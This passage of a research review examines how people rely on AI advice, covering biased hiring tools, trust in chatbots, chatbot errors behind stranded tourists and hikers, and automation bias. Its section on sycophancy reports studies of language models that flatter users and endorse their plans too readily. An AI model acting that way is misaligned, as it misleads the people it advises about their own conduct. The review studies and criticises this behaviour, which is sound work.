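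A few of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants favoured each side about as often as the AI did. People who had chosen fairly evenly on their own reproduced the AI's bias in either direction.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably protect them from its influence. Among those who rated its recommendations as poor, the chance of favouring white candidates for a high-status job still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Among those who said the recommendations had not been important to them, choices shifted by about 49 points on average when the recommendations contradicted American stereotypes, but by only 4 when they matched them. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

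This is strong evidence of reliance, but it is less clear that it was overtrust. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so a participant who had no preference lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie. Nor could anyone easily see that it was biased, since it made only three sets of recommendations and one of those was balanced. The harm appears when many people do the same thing and hundreds of equally good applicants lose their interviews because of their race. To show that people follow such a tool against the evidence, the researchers would have had to let it recommend the unqualified candidate, which it never did. (Participants chose him in about 15% of rounds anyway, and the researchers left those rounds out.)

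Professional recruiters might also behave differently from the participants, who earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work and would never have to work with the people they chose. Recruiters have more reason to be careful, but they may also have to review several hundred résumés in a morning.

Wilson and colleagues asked participants how good and how important the recommendations were, but not whether the AI understood the candidates. The experiment shows that people will follow a hiring tool, but not whether they do so because they see a mind in it.

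Applicants are more likely than recruiters to meet a machine with a face, since some companies now use animated characters to conduct interviews. *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color*, from the Technical University of Munich, describes a study with Lund University in which about 220 people took part in a short simulated interview of this kind. *How Fair Does AI Seem in Job Interviews?* (2026), from MCML, a Munich centre for machine learning, reports that applicants mostly trusted the character until it rejected them. People who shared either its gender or its skin colour felt most unfairly treated, rather than those who differed from it most. The character's appearance thus affected how people felt about a decision, but the study did not test whether an employer would be readier to accept a score from an interviewer with a face.

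### Is the alternative any better?

Mark Gray, who used Retorio at two companies in Denmark, told MIT Technology Review that the bigger question is whether people are better or worse judges of character. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites a 2004 field experiment in which identical résumés received 50% more calls from employers when the applicant's name sounded white. Rejecting a flawed score does not help applicants if the employer then uses a worse method.

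The best recent comparison of selection methods is a 2022 re-analysis by the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues. It found that earlier reviews had overcorrected their figures, which made many methods look too good. The table gives some of its estimates of the correlation (*r*) between each method's results and job performance. The last column converts *r* into the chance that, of two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher score will do the job better. For bell-shaped scores, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

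| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of cognitive ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Questionnaire on conscientiousness | 0.19 | 56% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

Standardised methods can therefore beat an informal chat, but the best one here is a person asking every applicant the same planned questions and scoring the answers consistently. A conscientiousness questionnaire does about as well as an unstructured interview, but it is cheap and may measure different things. If its results were unrelated to the interviewer's impressions, the two combined would have a correlation of about 0.27 with job performance and would choose the better of two applicants 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

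Psychologists have argued about personality scores for decades. Jarrett (2011), in *How not to spot personality test fakers*, calls personality tests an effective recruitment tool because conscientious and emotionally stable people tend to do better at work, but adds that applicants often answer dishonestly. Morgeson, Campion and colleagues (2007), in *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts*, see many potential problems in how employers use the tests.

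None of this research supports tools that infer personality from a résumé or a video. Evidence that a questionnaire predicts job performance applies only to that questionnaire, so a company that claims to measure the same traits by other means has to show that its own scores predict performance. An employer who is unsure whether to use AI for hiring should also not leave the question to a chatbot, because the language models examined in *BiasLab* (2026) uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring.

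### What the law requires

In the United States, the rules depend on where the employer is. Since 2020, Illinois has required companies that use AI to assess video interviews to tell applicants what general types of characteristics the AI considers. New York City bans automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias and the results are public. These audits don't test validity, so a program that scored applicants at random should pass because it would treat all groups alike. In April 2025, Wilson and Caliskan noted in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that few laws required audits of these tools.

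The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for recruiting and selecting staff as high-risk. *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Recruitingprozess*, a German legal guide by Tacke and Stoll, distinguishes the duties of the company that provides such a system from those of the employer that uses it. Under the original timetable, the rules for high-risk hiring tools would apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

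A job evaluation program that only adds up points by rules people wrote is probably not an AI system under the Act. Job evaluation instead falls under a directive on pay transparency, which EU countries had to put into national law by June 2026. The directive requires employers to compare the value of jobs by objective, gender-neutral criteria, including skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, but it doesn't set how many points each should earn.

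The AI Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the system's output. Awareness may not be enough, because in the Washington experiment even people who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices after seeing them.

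## Whether seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people take its advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured how much intelligence and feeling 410 American adults attributed to ChatGPT, and how often they switched from their own answers to ones they believed it had produced. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues did not ask the people who followed their biased hiring tool whether they thought it understood the candidates.

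### Colombia or Germany?

Each participant answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own answer. This advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its quality.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of conscious experience and of 20 mental states. Ten of the states concerned intelligence, such as knowing, remembering and planning, and ten concerned experience, such as enjoyment, fear and guilt. About half of the participants gave these ratings before the population questions, and the rest after.

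Participants got 62.7% of the questions right on their own, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. They disagreed with it on 38.6% of the questions and switched in 58.3% of those disagreements. The formula for the value of a disagreement gives:

**x/d = 1/2 + (0.625 − 0.627)/(2 × 0.386) ≈ 0.50**

Switching was therefore about as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as to correct a mistake. In a thousand questions, participants would have switched about 225 times, correcting about 114 wrong answers and giving up about 111 right ones. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, which was not a reliable improvement.

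By coincidence, people in Holbrook's first drone experiment also switched 58.3% of the time. The robot there was right in only 28% of disagreements, so switching that often made their decisions much worse, whereas it did no harm here.

Calling the participants gullible would be harsh. Suppose someone who gets 63% of the questions right expects ChatGPT to be right about populations 95% of the time, whether or not they know the answer themselves. They would expect to disagree with it on about 39% of the questions, which is almost exactly the rate that participants saw. They would also expect ChatGPT to be right in 92% of those disagreements, so they should switch nearly every time. The task gave participants no feedback on the right answers, so they had little chance to learn that the advice was much worse than this. Their switch rate was 57% in the first half of the task and 60% in the second.

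### Knowing, feeling and being conscious

On average, participants gave ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. When they rated its consciousness, 43% chose the lowest possible score, and half of all participants gave it 6 or less.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice. By a rough calculation from the researchers' statistical model, people who rated its intelligence 25 points higher switched answers in about eight more of every hundred disagreements. Among people who rated its intelligence equally, those who attributed more capacity for experience to it switched slightly less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased, and so a poor source of facts.

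People who thought ChatGPT more conscious did not take more of its advice. The correlation was close to zero (−0.10), and the researchers calculated that the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious also tended to attribute more intelligence and more experience to it, so opposite links between these two attributions and advice-taking may have cancelled out.

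People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), so a questionnaire alone would have given a different impression. Participants' ratings of how much they trusted ChatGPT on the population questions predicted their switching fairly well (0.58), but those ratings were only weakly related to belief in consciousness. Somebody may find ChatGPT agreeable and call it trustworthy without thinking that it knows Colombia's population.

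Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice on geography questions, while frequent users of digital assistants such as Siri took more of it.

### What could explain the correlation

The link between intelligence ratings and switching does not prove that one causes the other. Colombatto and colleagues varied the order of the tasks. This largely avoided a problem in the drone experiments, where participants rated the machine only after taking its advice. People gave ChatGPT about the same intelligence rating whether they had already seen its advice (60) or not (58).

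Other explanations remain. A person who knows little geography has good reason to switch often, and may also be more impressed by anything that answers geography questions. Someone who likes new technology may both rate ChatGPT generously and trust its answers when unsure.

The ratings are also ambiguous, as they were for the drone robot and the car called Iris. A participant who gives ChatGPT 90 out of 100 for "knowing" may mean only that its answers are usually right, not that it has a mind. Researchers could separate these two beliefs by telling half the participants that the program looks up each population in a United Nations table, which should make the advice seem more accurate and the program less like a thinker. If those participants switched more often, the expected accuracy would matter more than the apparent mind.

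### Experiments that make a chatbot seem more human

Other researchers have tested cause and effect by changing how human a chatbot seems. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans put 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what they believed was a language model. Everyone got the same answers, except that some began with "Here's what I found" and others with "Here's what the system found". Some people only read the answers, while others also heard them in a synthetic voice. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues used the same two variations in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (2026) to compare 1,530 people from four generations.

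In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) asked 115 people, mostly students, to each have 18 conversations with a chatbot. For about half of the participants, they instructed the chatbot to be more or less warm and more or less competent. For the others, they varied how well it seemed to understand the user's feelings and how much it seemed to share them.

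In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with a language model about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name and icon, varied the speed of its replies, used informal language, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and used a factual tone.

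Advertisers and journalists can also make a system seem human by how they describe it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people short descriptions of eight pairs of invented products, such as two health apps or two drones. In each pair, one description used humanlike language, such as the verbs "know", "decide" or "tell", and the other avoided it. Participants chose which product they would trust more, which they thought would give better results, or answered both questions in turn.

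In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed three groups different videos of about five minutes, based on Dennett's account of the ways to explain a complex system. One video explained how language models produce text, another explained what tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. A fourth group watched no video. The first study measured the beliefs of 470 people, and the second, nine months later, measured how 604 people used a model's answers.

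The table shows the effect of each change on how human the system seemed, on what people said about trusting it, and on what they did.

| What the researchers changed | Seemed more human? | Stated trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech added to text | Yes | Answers seemed more accurate, but the system no more trustworthy | Not measured |
| "I" instead of "the system" | No | Depended on the topic | Not measured |
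| Warmer replies | Yes | Slightly higher | Not measured |
| More competent replies | No | Much higher | Not measured |
| Humanlike design and manner | Yes | No overall difference | No overall difference in money entrusted |
| Humanlike product description | Not measured | No overall difference | Not measured |
| Video about companions | Yes | Lower than after the video about tools | No overall difference in following answers |

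Researchers can evidently make a chatbot seem more human with quite modest changes, but it is less clear what people believe when they say it seems human. Many people will rate a chatbot as conscious without having thought about whether it is. In an earlier survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 75% rated a chatbot as at least somewhat conscious, far more than the American ratings of ChatGPT would suggest. But when the researchers asked them to explain in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 22% how quickly the replies came.

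### Trust follows competence

The clearest evidence that different traits make a chatbot seem human and seem trustworthy comes from Kadambi and colleagues. Going from the coldest to the warmest version raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale and trust by 0.6. Going from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.3 points but had no detectable effect on human-likeness. Each participant encountered nine versions in turn, so the differences may have been more obvious to them than to someone who uses a single chatbot.

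This pattern helps explain why the friendliest version in the six-country experiment was not trusted more overall. People rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but no more intelligent or competent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that a humanlike manner may raise trust more effectively if it also makes people think the chatbot is capable and shares their goals.

A voice may sometimes make a chatbot's answers more convincing. In Cohn and colleagues' *Believing Anthropomorphism*, people rated answers as more accurate when they heard them as well as read them, although the wording was identical. The effect was small. By a rough calculation, someone with a 50% chance of giving a written answer one of the higher accuracy ratings would have had about a 55% chance if they also heard it. The published margin of error may be too small, since it is about a seventh of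 the margin for the same people's ratings of risk, but even with the larger margin, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was the same in every generation of participants.

Hearing the answers did not make people rate the system as more trustworthy overall or say they would be less likely to check an answer elsewhere. Neither study had a more direct measure of reliance than this stated intention to check.

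People who saw the system as more human rated it as more trustworthy, whichever version they had used. But one of the five questions in the researchers' measure of anthropomorphism asked how competent the system seemed, so part of that link came from the measure itself. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, rated the system lower than older people did on human-likeness, trustworthiness and accuracy. They may have trusted it less because they saw less of a mind in it, or they may have been harder to impress in general.

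Product descriptions made even less difference than voices. When people chose which product they would trust for themselves, they picked the one with the humanlike description 2,544 times (51%) and the other 2,441 times (49%). With nearly 5,000 choices, a general preference of more than a few percentage points would probably have shown up. However, Inie and colleagues found that people favoured humanlike descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. People aged 61 to 65 also favoured humanlike descriptions, but a strong preference in only one five-year age group needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

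Participants' comments suggest that they paid more attention to what each product would do and what would happen if it failed. One would sooner trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. Many trusted neither product and picked the less dangerous one because the survey required a choice. Participants could not try the products, so the study tests first impressions of an advertisement rather than trust in advice they had received.

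After watching the video about companions, people attributed more thinking to language models (5.0 out of 7, against 4.5 in the other groups) and more emotion (2.2 against 1.6). Yet they trusted the models' output less than people who had watched the video about tools (4.3 out of 7, against 4.8), so trust did not simply rise with the attribution of intelligence. Attributing feelings to the models may have reduced trust and offset the effect of attributing intelligence, as it seems to have done with the population questions. A simpler possibility is that the video about tools focused on tasks that language models do well.

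### What people did

In their second study, Chen and colleagues gave people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half also contradicted themselves. For example, one answer stated that the Jamaican government had completely banned diving at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that licensed companies took divers there.

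Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the video about companions, 75% after the one about machines, 74% after the one about tools and 76% after no video. These differences could easily be due to chance. Participants did not answer before seeing Theta's response, so the figures include some who would have given the same answer anyway and do not measure how often people switched.

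As in the study of ChatGPT, people who attributed more thinking to language models agreed with Theta more often, while attributing emotion made no detectable difference. The video about companions raised the attribution of thinking by only about half a point out of seven, with no detectable change in what people did. Even if the correlation were entirely causal, a rise that small would increase agreement with Theta by only about one and a half percentage points, far too little to detect with 604 people. The experiment therefore counts against a large effect of such messages, but it cannot show that seeing intelligence in a machine has no effect on reliance.

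The only clear difference between the groups was in how often they agreed with contradictory answers. All groups agreed with these less often than with consistent ones, but people who had watched the video about machines did so least, agreeing with 57% of them, compared with 62% across all groups. Their caution could not have made them more accurate in this test, because the researchers had made contradictory answers right just as often as consistent ones. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is usually a good reason to doubt an answer.

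Using Theta also changed some people's beliefs about language models. Among those who had watched the video about companions, people who had already worked with Theta's answers rated language models 5.4 out of 7 for thinking, compared with 5.8 among those who had not. The drop after the video about tools was similar. So attributing a mind to a machine and relying on it can be correlated partly because people revise their opinion of its mind when they see its work.

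Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured behaviour with a trust game played for real rewards. In such games, a player decides how much to give a partner, knowing that the amount will grow but that the partner may not return a fair share. People entrusted almost the same amount to the most and the least humanlike chatbot. The game involves no advice, so it doesn't test whether people would take a chatbot's advice, and someone could think a chatbot generous but still doubt its facts.

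Some countries differed from the overall average. A more humanlike chatbot increased stated trust among Brazilians, and one version reduced it among the Japanese, though the analysis was exploratory and covered many measures and groups. Studies of Americans alone may therefore miss groups whose trust does depend on how humanlike a chatbot seems.

In the experiment reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a warm manner also did not make an assistant more persuasive, nor did fitting its arguments to the user's situation. The neutral version, which did neither, was the most persuasive. Emojis may have made the warm assistants look less competent. The versions also differed in the length and readability of their answers, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of warmth. Participants' agreeableness and knowledge of AI predicted how much they relied on the assistant, but its style did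 not.

### Advice about one's own life

Questions about populations and fingerprints have right answers, which an adviser can know without having feelings. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner, though, may want an adviser who knows what a separation is like, so attributing experience to a chatbot could be a reason to take its advice. Colombatto and colleagues expect that emotions may matter more when people ask about relationships or mental health.

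Kadambi and colleagues compared people who talked to the chatbot about personal topics (relationships or a healthy lifestyle) with people who discussed factual ones (biology or American history). Those who discussed personal topics rated the chatbot as more humanlike (4.1 against 3.3 out of 7 in the warmth experiment) and felt closer to it. They did not report more trust, but each person discussed only one topic, so the comparison had only about 29 people on each side and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

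Its results on empathy are more informative, because every participant saw several versions of the chatbot. Participants trusted the chatbot about half a point more when it seemed better at working out what the user felt. When it seemed to share the user's feelings, they found it more human but trusted it no more. Even with empathy, people seem to have trusted the chatbot for what it could understand. However, the study again measured only stated trust, and did not count how many participants took the advice about their relationships.

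The effect of the word "I" also varied with the topic. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, people thought information about medication was more accurate and less risky when the system called itself "I", but thought information about careers was less accurate and riskier. The researchers suggest that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication but like someone with a mere opinion on careers. The differences were small and the explanation is a guess, but it would account for why there was no overall effect when all topics were combined.

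The best evidence on how people behave when making a personal decision comes from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told participants which kind of adviser they had. The study included 572 people, counting the human advisers.

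People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers. But on average they decided to give £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. These differences could be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a real effect. By a rough calculation, ChatGPT could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1.

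ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended almost the same thing. When they named a sum, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. The result therefore does not show that people ignored an adviser they claimed to trust. The researchers also did not measure how much of a mind people saw in ChatGPT, and only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human.

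Maier and colleagues also found that the model mostly agreed with users, which makes reliance harder to measure in conversations like these. When they asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested giving far less, and it endorsed the user's plan in 87% of the chats, compared with 47% for the human advisers. A switch rate counts only disagreements, so it is a poor measure of reliance on an adviser that seldom disagrees.

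## What happens when a chatbot's advice is wrong, and what reduces overtrust

On the first weekend of September 2026, hundreds of people arrived in Jurilovca, in eastern Romania, for a borscht festival that the village was not holding that year. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Tescan, 2026) reports that more than ten coaches came. The mayor reported asking ChatGPT about the festival and getting the answer that it was on that weekend.

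The mayor's question shows what ChatGPT would have told the visitors, but many of them may never have asked it. Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026) traces the mistake to a false report on social media, which ChatGPT then confirmed. Brumă's *Peste 10 autocare pline turiști au ajuns la un festival* (2026) reports that the mayor also blamed travel agencies. People who buy a seat on a coach trust the agency to have checked the date. The mayor's office had announced that there would be no festival, according to Sîrbu's *Sute de turiști, induși în eroare de AI* (2026), so one phone call would have been enough to find out.

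Anyone who checked the rumour with ChatGPT may have thought they had a second source, when the chatbot's answer could have come from the same posts. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had the same problem with two position estimates that used the same compass and speed data.

Tourists in Tasmania went looking for the Weldborough Hot Springs, which do not exist, after reading about them on a tour company's website. A marketing contractor had produced the article with AI, and the company's owner, who normally checked such articles, was abroad when it was published. The owner of the local hotel told CNN that she was getting about five calls a day about the springs, and at least two or three visitors (Ralphs, 2026, *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*). One group of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to bathe there (Saueurs, 2026, *How an AI-generated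 travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*). It seems wrong to describe these people as overtrusting a machine, because the article appeared under a tour company's name and also listed real springs, so they had little reason to suspect that nobody had checked it.

Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher, told CNN that research suggests 90% of AI-written itineraries contain mistakes. An itinerary contains many claims, so even a low error rate per claim can produce this result. If an itinerary contains 45 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^45, or about 10%. A traveller can therefore find the AI right about nearly everything and still have a wrong distance or opening time on almost every trip.

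### Hikers who planned with a chatbot

On August 30, 2026, three novice hikers set out at 3 a.m. for the summit of Mount Shasta in California. They had relied heavily on Gemini, Google's chatbot, for the route and the packing list, according to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). The sheriff's office said Gemini had advised them to take far less food and water than they needed. Climbers should turn back if they have not reached the summit by noon, but the three carried on and got there at about 7 p.m. They lost the route in the dark, one of them hurt his knee, and rangers reached them the next morning in a steep canyon.

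The hikers were novices and had little experience to check a packing list against. The chatbot's advice explains why they ran short of food better than why they reached the summit late and were still on the mountain at night. They could see what time it was and how far they still had to climb, and neither the sheriff nor the rangers reported that Gemini had told them to keep going. Nick Meyers, who manages the Forest Service's climbing and avalanche centre there, gave them credit for doing some research, but thought "they kind of turned their brains off".

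Meyers told Peterson (2026, *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*) about a case closer to the Arizona trucker's. A visitor had pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted, based on advice from AI, that she was allowed to. If she reported the advice correctly, this is overtrust, since the sign was direct evidence about that spot. Meyers's team also met a man at a trailhead whose AI-generated map put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain.

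News reports can exaggerate the chatbot's part in such accidents. In British Columbia, a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge, and the story spread across North America because he had planned the hike with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He later said he had also used Google Maps and AllTrails, a hiking app.

Rescue figures do not yet show a rise. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who reported using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. Peterson reports that Wyoming had 312 search and rescue calls by late October 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 385. Chatbots may cause some accidents and prevent others, and we can't separate these effects using a statewide total.

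### An easy task with misleading labels

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested how wrong advice affects people who could easily do the task without it. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether a patient had a made-up disease by judging which colour was more common. Half of them also saw a label above each image, "positive" or "negative", which supposedly came from an AI. The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples. It was wrong for all ten samples with one mixture of colours, which was 40% dark and 60% light for half the participants.

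In the first experiment, with 169 students, those without labels got 0.7 of these ten samples wrong on average, and those with labels got 2.2 wrong. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, also measured what happened when the labels disappeared. In the third, everyone had labels for half of the task, either the first or the second. The table gives the share of misleading samples people got wrong.

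| | No labels so far | With labels | After the labels had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 6% | 35% | 18% |
| Third experiment | 7% | 37% | 33% |

Across the 60 samples in the second experiment, people working alone made about one mistake, and people with labels made three or four. The labels were right 83% of the time, but participants were right about 99% of the time on their own, so when the two disagreed, the label was nearly always wrong. Participants would have done better to ignore the labels. The spread of the scores suggests that some people copied most of the wrong labels and others copied hardly any.

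The mistakes continued after the advice stopped. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned the AI's wrong rule. The third experiment makes the second explanation more plausible, because the error rate hardly fell. People who had worked with the labels also tended to classify samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's mistake.

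In the first two experiments, people who made more mistakes tended to think the AI was more helpful and more accurate (correlations of 0.54 to 0.64). Anyone who looked carefully at the samples could have spotted the AI's mistakes, so these people may have been copying the labels without checking them. This correlation disappeared in the third experiment.

The AI in these experiments was a coloured label with one word on it, so it could not argue for its advice as a chatbot can. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares language models with human persuaders in conversation. A language model became more persuasive if it had been helpful on earlier questions, even though half of the answers it argued for on the final questions were wrong. Being helpful earlier did not make human persuaders more persuasive.

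It is reasonable to trust an adviser more after it has been right several times, and these participants had no warning that its accuracy would fall. But human persuaders also gained most clearly from being right, and did worst when they argued for claims they correctly believed were false. Perhaps people sound less convincing when they defend something they don't believe. If a language model's arguments for wrong answers can be as fluent as its arguments for right ones, its users don't get that clue.

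### Flattering chatbots

Some bad advice pleases the person who asked for it. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common it was in 11 language models then in use. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose top comment said the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models found the writer not at fault in 51% of these cases.

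A top comment is no proof of guilt, but suppose the readers were right. Suppose also that a chatbot clears 90% of the people who really were in the right (an invented figure), and that somebody thinks it equally likely that they were right or wrong. If the chatbot clears them, the chance that they were right rises only to about 64%:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51) ≈ 0.64

If the chatbot blames them instead, the chance that they were wrong rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.10), or about 83%, so disapproval from such a chatbot is considerably more informative than approval.

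Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of one of four such posts and read an AI response that either cleared or blamed them. In the second, 800 people discussed a quarrel of their own with a language model for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they had been and how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the flattering model than with the critical one.

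| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

For people's own quarrels, this meant they were about one point more certain on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. These are substantial effects for a single conversation, and they did not reliably vary with personality, attitudes to AI or other traits.

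The experiments had no neutral group, however. Participants got either flattery or criticism, and the criticism treated their behaviour as unacceptable whatever they had done. So the one-point gap may come partly from flattery making people surer of themselves and partly from criticism making them less sure, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Nobody observed whether people apologised. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to hold their ground.

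People trusted the flattering model much as they accept a flattering personality report, because they took agreeable content as a sign of a good source. They also called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as they called the critical model so. Danis's participants rated how well a personality report described them, and the gap between favourable and unfavourable reports was larger than any gap in trust here. This may be because people find it easier to reject a description than to change their opinion of its author.

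A stock personality report is easier to expose than wrong advice from a chatbot. Stagner's personnel managers discovered the trick as soon as they compared their sheets, but two people who compare their chats will find different texts about different quarrels. A better check is to describe the same quarrel from the other person's point of view in a new conversation and see whether the chatbot now sides with that person.

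### What changes as chatbots improve

When a chatbot becomes more accurate, people who follow it are right more often, and following it blindly becomes harder to criticise. Suppose that somebody answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and that this person's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's. With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, they disagree on 38% of the questions. With one that is right 98% of the time, they disagree on 30.8%. The formula for the value of a disagreement gives:

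**80% accurate: x/d = 1/2 + (0.80 − 0.70)/(2 × 0.38) ≈ 0.63**

**98% accurate: x/d = 1/2 + (0.98 − 0.70)/(2 × 0.308) ≈ 0.95**

| In a thousand questions | 80% accurate | 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 380 | 308 |
| Only the chatbot is right | 240 | 294 |
| Only the person is right | 140 | 14 |
| Both are wrong | 60 | 6 |

Someone who always follows the better chatbot makes 20 mistakes in a thousand questions, compared with 200 when following the weaker one and 300 when answering alone. But someone who asks the better chatbot ten times as many questions will act on as many wrong answers as they would have with the weaker one.

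The remaining mistakes are harder to catch. If this person looks up the correct answer in ten disagreements with the weaker chatbot, the chance of finding no chatbot mistakes is about 1%. With the better chatbot it is about 63%, and most people who find no mistakes in ten checks will see little reason to keep checking. In the tissue experiments, people copied more of the wrong labels in the second half of the task than in the first. Vicente and Matute suggest fatigue or growing trust as possible reasons. Drivers and ships' officers have had much longer than the people in those experiments to get used to equipment that seldom fails.

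Disagreement may also be a less reliable warning than the calculation suggests. A better chatbot may fail mostly on hard questions, which people also get wrong. If the person gave the same wrong answer as the chatbot on all 20 questions it got wrong, the chatbot would be right in every disagreement, and nothing would prompt the person to check its mistakes.

### Stating uncertainty

A chatbot can help people decide what to check by marking doubtful answers. Chen and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that people rely less on language models that convey uncertainty. Relying less is an improvement only if the uncertainty is expressed mainly on wrong answers.

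Suppose the weaker chatbot adds "I'm not sure" to 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. In the 380 disagreements, it would flag 98 wrong answers and 48 right ones. A person who followed every answer except the flagged ones would avoid 98 mistakes and make 48 new ones, raising their accuracy from the 80% they would get without flags to 85%. If the chatbot flagged the same number of answers at random, their accuracy would fall from 80% to about 76%.

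With the 98% accurate chatbot, even the well-placed flags would do harm if people rejected the flagged answers. In the 308 cases where the chatbot and the person disagree, it would flag about 10 wrong answers and 59 right ones, and rejecting them all would lower the person's accuracy from 98% to 93%. When a very accurate adviser expresses doubt, it makes sense to look the answer up but rarely to prefer one's own guess.

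### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives people something to examine, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chen and colleagues report that explanations have increased people's reliance on AI in several studies. They also cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people were much better at noticing whether a language model's answers were consistent than whether they were correct. A consistent explanation may therefore persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

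*Confirmation bias* (2025) studied how well people can judge a language model's answers, and its results are more encouraging. People moved less towards the model's guess when it was wrong than when it was right. When the guess was wrong, people who saw arguments were also more accurate than people who saw none, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

The researchers also read 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer despite a wrong guess from the model. In 40 of them, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. So an explanation seems to help most when people test it. But testing every answer takes effort, and most of that effort will go to answers that were right.

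Checking an independent source can help however persuasive the chatbot is. The sheriff's office in California advised hikers to call the ranger station, which takes a few minutes and can catch a wrong packing list or a closed trail. A link under a chatbot's answer is useful only if the reader opens it and the source is reliable. A link to the Tasmanian article would have supported the false claim that the hot springs existed.

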